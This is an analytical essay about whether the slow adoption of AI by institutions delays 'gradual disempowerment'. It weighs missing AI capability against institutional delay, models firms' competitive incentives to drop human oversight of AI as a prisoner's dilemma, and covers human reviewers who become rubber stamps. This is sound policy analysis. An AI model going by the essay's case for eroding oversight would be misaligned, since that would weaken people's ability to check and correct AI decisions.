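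Some legal limits on AI don't depend on its accuracy, such as bans on using it for social scoring and laws that reserve a decision for someone who must answer for it. People might want a human judge, or a minister whom parliament can question, even if AI made better decisions. These limits could survive much more capable AI for as long as voters and legislatures support them. Professional licenses are more vulnerable because their main justification is to protect the public from incompetence. Evidence that AI is competent undermines that justification even while the law stays the same.

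Rules that require a person to sign off on AI decisions are likely to remain in law but become less effective. As a system makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have less reason to look for them and get less practice at finding them. A benefits office could obey the law in full while its clerks approved every decision the system proposed. A legislature could counter this by requiring enough time for each case, staff who can still do the work without AI, and regular tests with planted errors. It could also require human decisions only for a smaller number of important choices, where people seem to pay more attention.

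## Is the delay in adoption a sign of missing capability?

A bank that doesn't let AI approve loans may be slow to change, or AI may not yet be able to do part of the work. Because models do so well on benchmarks, outsiders can easily blame the institution for a delay caused by a missing ability. If missing abilities explain most of the delay, then AI progress sets the pace of gradual disempowerment, and the adoption lag is much shorter than the gap between benchmark scores and real use suggests.

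### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known case that slow adoption reflects missing abilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, he called talk of diffusion lags "cope" and argued that firms would find a truly humanlike AI much easier to take on than a new employee. On this view, if firms are slow to adopt today's AI, it must lack abilities that employees have.

Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small judgments, which change from day to day. Training a model for each one wouldn't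 be worthwhile, whereas a person picks them up from a few corrections.

Current models can keep notes between sessions, but Patel doubts that notes are enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a line of students who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next. However long the line, no student would play well on the first try. The students lack "continual learning", the ability to build experience into the mind itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers can update a model only by retraining it on everything it already knew plus the new material, which is slow and expensive.

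Patel's own business is a small test of the argument. He wants to use AI, and presumably no regulator or old computer system stands in his way. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay from June 2025, he estimated he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for producing the show. Models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he couldn't teach them to do better, so he kept hiring people. In November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor. One podcast is a tiny sample, and choosing clips is partly a matter of taste, but slow institutions can't explain this case.

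His argument from revenue is weaker. He wrote in December 2025 that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that matched knowledge workers, and that AI labs were earning about a ten-thousandth of that. But revenue would also be low if the AI were good enough and companies were slow to buy it. Competition could keep revenue low even after AI had fully replaced those workers. If a $60,000 job took $600 of computing, and rival labs sold the work at cost, their revenue would be 1% of the wages they replaced.

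The comparison with hiring does suggest how quickly AI could be adopted if it were a true substitute for a worker. Suppose a fifth of the people in an office leave each year and the office fills every vacancy with AI. After three years, people would hold 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of the jobs, without any dismissals. But hiring also has legal limits. A surgeon who moves abroad usually has to requalify before operating, however skilled she is, so Patel's argument fits ordinary office work much better than medicine or the courts.

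Patel no longer expects the missing ability, human-level continual learning, to take long. In December 2025 he thought it might take another five to ten years, and found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without it could work out how to build it. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he thought AI research resembled the well-defined mathematics problems that AI had begun to solve in large numbers, and expected superintelligence by 2030. On this view, institutions rely on AI very little until it can learn as people do, and then hand over a great deal to it within a few years.

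### AI that does the integration itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects rapid adoption, but it thinks AI has already begun to spread unusually fast. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group argues that they focus on the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

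The group contrasts two ways for AI to enter a hospital. To install a sepsis-prediction tool, the medical director has to meet with everyone affected, pay the vendor millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the tool to the hospital's systems, and send doctors for training. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan with ChatGPT only has to type it in. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group attributes this rapid uptake to chatbots being general and somewhat humanlike, so that a lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal.

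The 76% figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Even if 76% is right, these doctors could adopt AI quickly because their hospitals didn't have to change. A hospital whose doctors all consult ChatGPT still needs as many doctors as before, so the doctors keep their implicit control.

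The group makes a stronger case against measuring AI's importance by hours of use. Several news outlets suggested that AI had determined the US tariffs of April 2025, because four popular models gave much the same odd formula. The government denies this, but an official could have obtained the formula in a single session, which would not have shown up in any survey of working hours.

For institutions, the more important claim is that AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to old records, and the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help labs influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If that share is p, and AI does it s times as fast, then

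new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose a benefits office needs 24 months to integrate AI. Half of that time goes to software and records, and half to legal review, negotiation and training. If AI makes the technical half ten times as fast, integration takes 24 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 13.2 months. Even if the technical half took no time, integration would still take 12 months. The office could get below that only by letting AI do much of the legal review and negotiation, which would require already trusting AI with important work.

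Better models could also end an office's doubts quite suddenly. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point to Narayanan in their April 2025 debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She suggested that AI is unreliable because it is still below human level at one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If a case requires 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself completes the case 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. If it learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step is right 99.5% of the time, and it completes about 90% of cases. An office that had reasonably rejected the earlier model for years could then adopt the improved one at once.

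Narayanan accepted that the reliability gap might close quickly, but thought it would more likely take a long time. He said he would change his mind if a general-purpose assistant worked well out of the box in 2025 or 2026, or if there were evidence that AI companies were letting AI make decisions across broad areas of their own business.

### Fast, but not instant

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that adoption would be "extremely fast, but not instant." When Patel put his "cope" argument to him, Amodei agreed that a "country of geniuses in a data center," his phrase for very powerful AI, didn't exist yet, and said everyone in Washington would know if it did. But he insisted that delays in adoption are real even when a product works.

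Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a developer can start using right away. At a large company, lawyers have to review it, a security team has to approve it, and someone has to persuade executives that it is worth, say, $50 million. The executives then have to explain the decision to the managers below them and plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. As a result, startups adopt a new product "many months" before a big company that sells food. AI could do some of this work, such as rewriting an old program that checks code before release, but he pointed out that someone still has to tell it to.

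Amodei's figures imply much faster adoption than the surveys do. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If this were the early part of a logistic curve, the growth rate r would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and revenue would take 4.4/2.3 ≈ 1.9 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual total. Amodei expected revenue from even very powerful AI to grow perhaps three- to tenfold a year once it reached hundreds of billions of dollars. At threefold growth, r is about 1.1 and the same rise would take four years. The Census Bureau's count of American firms using AI implied just under nine years.

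Unlike the Census count, revenue reflects how much customers use AI. But some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from rivals, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the forecast. Even so, he treats security reviews and budget meetings as a serious limit, though not one that takes decades to overcome, which is notable from someone who sells AI and thinks its abilities are growing exponentially.

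### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

In his keynote, Narayanan answered the drop-in worker argument with the example of the electric motor. He pointed out that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement when they first swapped steam engines for motors, but they had to redesign their factories.

This analogy is weaker than it looks. Motors replaced steam engines, but owners gained little because energy was a small part of their costs. Labor is a far larger cost for most employers, so an AI worker that could take over a person's job would save a lot of money even if nothing else in the office changed.

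Elsewhere in the keynote, Narayanan comes close to agreeing with Patel. He thinks slow adoption partly explains why people use AI for so much less of their work than they apparently could, but he suspects that those who try AI without much success may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. They cite reliability as their main concern. He argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision. If he is right, a benefits office that wanted AI to decide claims unsupervised would need a system built for that purpose, and would lose the ease of adoption that the AI Futures Project attributes to general-purpose systems.

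The size of the gap between possible and actual use depends on what counts as possible. Suppose a model can complete 70% of an office's tasks in a single trial but only 40% of them every time in repeated trials, and the office relies on it for 10%. Judged by single trials, the gap between capability and use is 60 percentage points. At least 30 of those points reflect the model's unreliability, so slow adoption by the office can explain at most 30.

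It is harder to say what AI needs in order to learn an office's work. Patel's biologist knows how her laboratory prepares slides, but perhaps nobody has written it down. The lab could write down what its staff know, or a developer could build an AI that learns as a new employee would. Economists would call these solutions substitutes, and when either would be enough, there may be no single binding constraint.

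Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can build the drop-in worker first and deploy it afterward. They explain why in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 statement they wrote with three of the *AI 2027* authors. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't create it in a lab, because it would have to learn from a feedback loop with the real world. On that account, a drop-in worker would already have spent years learning in many workplaces. Cotra suggested that AI might instead learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and transfer them to messier work. Narayanan told her that such transfer would be strong evidence against his thesis.

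The two camps agree more than their reputations suggest. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that before strong AGI, industries will hand over tasks fairly gradually, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build new workflows around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps therefore accept that sufficiently capable AI can overcome slow adoption, but they disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

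Some of the statement is already out of date. It forecast that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within a year. Patel reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team's timelines have since "shrunk dramatically." Other researchers still expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's summary of a November 2026 discussion, gives Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* authors, expects superintelligence in 2027.

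### The same AI under different rules

Comparing how different institutions adopt the same AI can help separate slow adoption from missing capability. Startups and large companies can both buy Claude Code, so the delay of many months that Amodei describes is hard to attribute to the model. The comparison is imperfect because AI may handle a startup's new code more easily than a bank's old code. It also concerns the decision to buy, and a company may take much longer to rebuild its work around a product than to approve it.

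Utah's prescription chatbot is a cleaner case, because the state's waiver let it take over work from doctors without becoming more capable.

Radiology and translation are less clear cases. Radiologists need a medical license, and regulators review much of the AI they use. Translators mostly face no such barriers, and according to Narayanan, AI came close to human parity in translation nearly a decade ago. If strict rules were the only thing keeping people in work, translators should have lost far more jobs than radiologists. But the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, and the number of radiologists has grown, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would nearly disappear within five years.

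Patel could reasonably reply that near parity on a test isn't parity on a real contract. Narayanan prefers a different explanation, that demand grows when work becomes cheaper. People could translate almost unlimited amounts of text, and faster scans lead to more scans. If he is right, the number of jobs is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Suppose the amount of translated text grows tenfold while translators' output stays the same. No translator loses a job, but their share of all translation falls from 100% to 10%. That share matters more for slow failure than the number of translators does.

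### Before and after better models

Another test is to follow one kind of work while AI improves. Models became much better between 2024 and 2026, yet people who used AI in a given week still used it for only about 15% or 16% of their working hours. This seems to count against the capability hypothesis, but Patel has a good answer. If most jobs require learning on the job, and models have barely improved at that, progress in mathematics and coding shouldn't change those jobs much.

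His answer makes the capability hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always point to another missing ability. Patel wrote in 2025 that models would probably be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and that he would then say they still needed "X, Y, and Z." He thinks it is rational to revise one's idea of what a job requires when an impressive model turns out to be unable to do it. That may be so, but the hypothesis is easier to test when he names the missing abilities in advance, as he has with continual learning.

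Amodei named another such ability beforehand when he said in February 2026 that AI's difficulty in operating a computer was one of the things blocking its deployment. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, but he thought models still had to become more reliable at it. If he was right, firms' reliance on AI for ordinary office work should rise noticeably once models are reliable enough, even in firms that haven't reorganized.

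Programming has already changed this much in some places. A major 2025 study, which Patel mentioned to Amodei, found that experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The two results come from very different groups, and AI companies are unusually eager adopters. But the results suggest that where people want to use AI and face few barriers, reliance can rise within months of AI becoming good enough.

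### Programming as the check

Regulation can't explain much of what happens in software, where programmers adopted AI quickly. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, AI's effects there should be dramatic, but Narayanan argues that they aren't. He and Kapoor looked at layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and found that in every case the company was under financial pressure and AI was a convenient excuse.

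Part of the reason is that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, as Narayanan estimates. If AI does that third ten times as fast, the formula used earlier for the benefits office gives a total time of 2/3 + 1/30 = 70% of what it was, so output can rise by about 43%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 50%. The study of GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found 30% more releases, the gain we would expect if AI made coding a little over three times as fast. Such a modest gain is compatible with very fast adoption.

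People may still do the other two-thirds because AI can't, or because the team chooses to keep that work. In February 2026, Amodei thought AI would handle programming from end to end within one or two years. He distinguished this from AI writing 90% of the code, which had already happened at Anthropic and which he called a very weak criterion. He said that even if AI could do all of today's programming tasks, engineers might still have jobs managing it. If models become able to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and teams still keep those tasks, that would be good evidence that institutions can hold back capable AI.

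Programming may also be a misleading guide to other work, because most jobs have no record comparable to a codebase. Amodei said that customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can read the whole codebase at the start of a task. Patel replied that programming is special in this way because the code itself stores much of what a new employee would have to learn.

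Some government offices, though, might have this knowledge in writing. A benefits office keeps written rules, files on every claimant, and reasons for past decisions. If a lack of written knowledge is what stops AI elsewhere, such an office should be easier to automate than Patel's podcast, even though it changes much more slowly. One way to test this is to compare lightly regulated work with thorough records, such as bookkeeping, to similar work that people mostly learn by watching colleagues. If AI use in bookkeeping grew nearly as fast as in programming while the other work lagged, Patel's explanation would look strong. If bookkeeping lagged too, slow organizations would be the more likely cause of the delay.

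### How far the evidence separates the hypotheses

The evidence suggests that missing capability doesn't fully explain the delay in adoption. Utah's waiver and the slower uptake of Claude Code at large companies show delays that could end without a better model. But capability still seems to matter, so slow institutions are unlikely to explain nearly all of the delay. Patel's podcast faces none of the usual institutional barriers, yet he still can't hand its editing over to AI. Narayanan's own emphasis on reliability also supports this.

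Patel's view is much harder to distinguish from the coupled hypothesis. Both predict that reliance on AI will jump when models can learn on the job, and that hasn't happened yet. An AI that keeps learning might also become hard to remove. Patel expects that replacing one would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one from scratch.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations sooner. A government could choose forty similar offices and give twenty of them the money, legal permission and time to rebuild around an existing AI model. The other twenty would receive each new model as it came out. If the rebuilt offices soon relied on AI for most of their decisions without making more mistakes than before, the existing model was good enough, and the capability hypothesis would be wrong for that kind of work. If they tried hard and still had to give the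 decisions back to their clerks, Patel would be right.

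## Competitive pressure to adopt AI, and resistance to it

A benefits office has no rivals, so it can take years to adopt AI without losing claimants to a faster office. Most companies do have rivals, and if slow adopters lose business to faster ones, competition could shorten the adoption lag even without better models. Workers, voters and professional bodies can also slow adoption, though they get much less attention in most accounts of gradual disempowerment.

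### Four incentives to hand work over

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives that would push an economy toward AI, chiefly competitive pressure. They expect AI to become faster and better than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so a company that insists on close human oversight would fall behind one that gives AI more control. Competition would then push firms to rely on AI rather than just use it.

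AI labor is also easy to copy. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power. This favors companies that can grow without hiring. But a company must still fit the model to its records and procedures. A chain of 200 identical shops could do that work once, while a group that owns 200 different businesses might have to do it 200 times.

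Gaps in governance add to the pressure, because employers face taxes and rules on human labor that mostly don't apply to AI.

The remaining incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people neglect skills they expect AI to take over. This can reinforce itself, because as trained people become scarce, firms need AI more and training looks even less worthwhile.

Programming offers some evidence of this. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already managed their code on GitHub when its AI assistant, Copilot, went on sale to companies in January 2023. These firms review their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed. Each review brings together the legal, security and purchasing staff who would have to approve a new tool, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated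 to their hiring plans. By comparing them with firms still waiting for a review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while departures from the firms didn't rise.

These firms cut junior hiring after they adopted the tool, so the result only partly supports the claim that disinvestment comes before automation. But it suggests how a profession could run short of experts without any layoffs. The firms kept hiring experienced engineers, and wanted better-qualified ones, but hired fewer of the juniors who would normally become experienced engineers later.

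In a survey of 1,435 German firms, managers also expected AI to reduce hiring at all levels over two years, especially at entry level (Rost and Stephany, 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*). They were less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit when the work required judgment. IBM, by contrast, is tripling its graduate hiring even though its AI agent answers 94% of human-resources queries, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026).

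The Copilot study also found that a year after its scheduled review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm whose review was still to come. Both could buy the same product, so the difference came from when decision-makers were scheduled to meet rather than from AI capability. Still, this kind of delay lasts months or a few years, not decades. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had adopted Copilot.

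### Why two firms might both drop human oversight

Suppose two firms compete for the same customers, and both pay people to check AI's decisions closely. The table shows one firm's annual earnings, in millions of dollars, depending on what each firm does.

| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops oversight | 12 | 8 |

If the rival keeps oversight, the firm earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. The firm therefore earns more by dropping oversight in either case, and the rival faces the same choice. Both drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep oversight wouldn't help unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would gain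 by breaking it.

These payoffs depend on how much oversight costs and how much damage unchecked AI does. They would arise if oversight cost each firm 3, unchecked errors cost it 5, and a firm that dropped oversight could use its lower prices or faster service to take customers worth 4 from a rival that hadn't. If only one firm drops oversight, it earns

10 + 3 − 5 + 4 = 12,

and its rival earns 10 − 4 = 6. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and each earns

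10 + 3 − 5 = 8.

If unchecked errors cost more than 7, dropping oversight wouldn't pay even for the first firm to do it. If they cost less than 3, both firms would be better off without oversight, and only people who wanted humans to stay in charge would object. The dilemma exists only when errors cost between 3 and 7. As AI becomes more reliable, the cost could fall from above 7, through the dilemma, to below 3. A firm therefore gains a competitive advantage by keeping oversight while AI is unreliable and by dropping it once AI is reliable. This fits the coupled hypothesis better than the idea that competition speeds up adoption regardless of what AI can do.

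Liability law can raise the cost of errors, and a legal requirement for oversight can take away a firm's choice to drop it. If customers could see which firm had people checking its decisions, and preferred that firm, the one that dropped oversight might gain no customers.

The cost of oversight may also rise as AI improves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI gets more reliable. In the example, the 3 would grow and the 5 would shrink, and both changes would make dropping oversight more attractive.

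*The AI Layoff Trap* itself models a different dilemma, in which firms replace so many workers that they lose customers. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, s, but the lost worker's spending, ℓ, falls on all N firms in the market. Integration gets harder as a firm automates more, at a rate k. Each firm then chooses to automate a share of its jobs equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k,

whereas (s − ℓ) / k would give the firms the highest combined profit. With the paper's illustrative values, which imply s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35 as fractions of the wage, and k set to 1, firms in a market with many competitors automate 70% of jobs. Two competitors would automate 52.5%, and a monopolist would stop at 35%, the best share for profits.

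In the model, k represents the difficulty of adopting AI. If k is 2 instead of 1, the competitive market automates only 35% of jobs. If AI makes its own integration easier, k falls and competition has a larger effect. The model doesn't capture how quickly this happens, because each firm makes only one choice.

Public agencies don't face this kind of competition, but Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI for other reasons, such as lower costs and rivalry with other states. They add that AI systems, if rulers can control them, don't build their own power bases as officials sometimes do. A ruler might therefore want to replace officials with AI even if it did the work no better.

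### Thresholds and sudden jumps

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year. If executives are waiting to see what others do, adoption could stay low for a long time and then rise very quickly.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that has to act before that person will. Granovetter gives the example of 100 people in a square who might riot. One will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, the first person still breaks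 a window but nobody follows, even though the crowd is almost identical.

Granovetter lists the spread of innovations among the model's uses. If F(r) is the share of firms whose threshold is at or below r, and r is the share that has already acted, then

share acting in the next round = F(r).

Suppose a firm's threshold is the share of its industry that must let AI make decisions without close oversight before the firm will do so too. Thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary, is 12 percentage points, the process stops when about 4% of firms have acted. If it is 13 points, the share rises round by round as follows:

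3%, 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 16%, 23%, 45%, 94%.

The average firm is equally cautious in both cases, but a slightly wider spread of thresholds leads nearly every firm to adopt AI. Granovetter puts the tipping point at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Someone who surveyed these firms in the fifth round would find that 8% had adopted AI and might reasonably conclude that the other 92% were strongly opposed.

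Real executives don't follow fixed thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) models people who sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act once it is. In the model, a little of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, because one missing person no longer stopped everyone else. It could also set off a cascade in a group where nobody had been willing to go first. Both effects were stronger in larger groups, and an economy has many firms.

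There is little evidence that AI adoption has worked this way so far. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a study of text from over 1.1 million German, Austrian and Swiss websites. The study found that AI spread among firms like an epidemic between 2019 and 2021, through nearby firms and business networks. Firms seem to influence one another, but simple contagion can produce a smooth logistic curve without a sudden jump. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption among these large companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with slow but accelerating growth outside the technology sector. The Census Bureau's count of American firms using AI also rose smoothly in 2026. But these figures measure use, and firms could reach a tipping point in dropping oversight long after most had started using AI.

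Even a sudden change of mind wouldn't make firms rely on AI immediately, because each round lasts as long as firms need to reorganize. If reorganizing takes two years, the eleven rounds in the example take 22 years, but the rise from 23% to 94% takes only the last four years.

### Cutting jobs before AI has proved itself

Many executives are already planning for abilities they expect AI to gain. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. But Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that only 32% of executives thought their organization was good at combining people with AI. In a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 80% of the companies reported workforce reductions.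 Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that these cuts did not correlate with higher returns.

Investment in AI also runs ahead of measured results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, who said on average that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about revenue and jobs implied a gain of only 0.6%. The researchers suggest that the revenue may come later, though one of them, John Graham, told Fortune (2026) that the gains were more of a wish than a realized fact. Still, 85% of the firms expected to invest in AI in 2026, up from 59% in 2025.

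The same survey is evidence against mass layoffs in anticipation of AI. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, and cutting labor costs was among their weaker reasons for investing. Cuts like Block's are unusual, and companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Some companies have also reversed their cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes two examples. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer-service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to save money. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had performed worse than expected. According to Illingworth, a Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly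 believed that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a good car.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. According to the headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026), employers are asking back nearly 20% of American workers whom AI replaced. The figure comes from a survey by SHL, a company that sells employment tests. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes it as a share of all the American workers surveyed. If that is right, and the sample was typical, employers would have replaced and then recalled almost a fifth of the American workforce, which would contradict executives' reports that AI has barely affected employment. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. It expects them to refill half of those jobs, but offshore or at lower wages, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*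 (Stan, 2026).

In terms of the two-firm example, Klarna and Ford underestimated the cost of errors. Market pressure probably helped push them back toward employing people, so competition doesn't always favor AI. But Ford could reverse course only because it could still find 350 veteran engineers. If firms stop training juniors, a company that makes the same mistake in twenty years may have no experienced people to bring back.

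### Jedlička's critique

The reversals are examples of negative feedback, in which a change produces effects that slow it down. In his August 2026 paper, Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both leave out negative feedback.

Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of job-satisfaction reviews and hundreds of announcements of layoffs and AI investments, and found that AI-related layoffs turn employees against AI. They also found that employees' attitudes are among the strongest predictors of how productive a firm becomes when it uses AI. A company that lays people off to profit from AI may therefore profit less, even if its remaining employees never organize.

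Jedlička is most concerned with organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Neither revolt had much lasting direct effect, but he thinks workers threatened by AI may do better because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

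He also draws on a psychological theory called reactance, which predicts that people will try to restore a freedom they feel is under threat. On this theory, people could oppose AI even if it hasn't cost them money. A parent might object to an AI tutor because it seems to take over decisions about the child, even if the lessons are good.

Lock-in, another process on his list, makes early choices hard to reverse. His example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over how far apart the rails of a track should be. Lock-in doesn't clearly count against gradual disempowerment. An old computer system can delay an agency's adoption of AI for years, but once the agency has rebuilt itself around AI, the same inertia makes the AI hard to remove.

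His last objection is that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. He expects the European Union's labor protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy to produce different results from America's looser rules. If so, people might lose influence in some countries long before others, and the later countries could learn from what went wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. But the police would first have to adopt AI and learn to rely on it. If they do so as slowly as other institutions, protest should remain effective for longer than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

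### Whether resistance has slowed adoption

Jedlička cites hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' strike as examples of resistance. He concedes that current protests aren't large enough to stop AI from spreading. Of his examples, the screenwriters' strike had the clearest effect on how employers use AI, since the contract that ended it bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. New York and Los Angeles have restricted students' use of AI, but the Utah medical board's objections haven't ended the state's AI prescription program.

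This resistance has not visibly slowed adoption across the economy. Resistance seems to work where people have some power over the institution, as the screenwriters did because studios couldn't make new shows without them. That power is a form of implicit control, so it would disappear if studios no longer needed writers. Resistance is therefore likely to be more effective before institutions rely on AI, and slow adoption gives people more time to resist.

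Weak protests today are also poor evidence that protests will stay weak. Granovetter's model applies to both strikes and innovations, because a worker takes less risk by joining a large strike than a small one. Jedlička cites the model to explain why upheavals surprise even the people who take part in them. He accepts that disempowerment might proceed for a long time much as "Gradual Disempowerment" describes before sudden unrest interrupted it.

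The usual reply is that resistance in one country only gives another country the advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind, and they expect those who resist to be displaced "eventually."

How quickly competition displaces countries that resist AI depends on how much AI adds to growth. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that resists AI grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 4%, it will be only about 21% larger after ten years, since (1.04 / 1.02)^10 ≈ 1.21. The country that resisted would be poorer than if it had adopted AI, but it would hardly be displaced, and it could still adopt AI later. If AI raised the other country's growth to 20%, its economy would be about five times as large after ten years. The reply therefore holds only if AI is far more productive than anything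 the surveys have detected so far.

Competitive pressure affects some kinds of work much more than others. A film studio could buy scripts from a country without a writers' union, and a manufacturer could lose its export markets to rivals that use AI. But a claimant can't apply to a foreign benefits office, and parents can't easily send their children to school abroad. A country could keep people in charge of its courts, schools and welfare offices for a long time at a modest cost. It would have much less freedom with its army, since a rival's military advantage can be decisive long before the two countries' economies differ much in size.

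## Which parts of slow failure need economy-wide adoption, and which need only a few adopters

A country could automate its entire army and still look like a slow adopter of AI. The Census Bureau's biweekly count of AI users covers only businesses, and in a count that included the army, it might appear as one employer among millions. If a few institutions hold much of a society's influence, low adoption across the economy is weak evidence that people are keeping their influence.

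### Weighting adoption by influence

A better measure would give each institution a weight, w, equal to its share of all influence over society. Multiply that by a, the share of its decisions that the institution has handed to AI, and add up the results for all n institutions:

influence-weighted adoption = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Imagine a society with 1,000 institutions. Ten of them hold half of all influence and have handed over 80% of their decisions. The other 990 share the remaining influence and have handed over 5%. The plain average is

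(10 × 80% + 990 × 5%) / 1,000 = 5.75%,

while influence-weighted adoption is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%.

The plain average can also overstate influence-weighted adoption. If the ten influential institutions had handed over 5% and the other 990 had handed over 80%, the average would be 79.25%, but influence-weighted adoption would still be 42.5%.

The answer depends heavily on the weights. If the ten institutions in the original example held a fifth of all influence, the weighted figure would fall from 42.5% to 20%.

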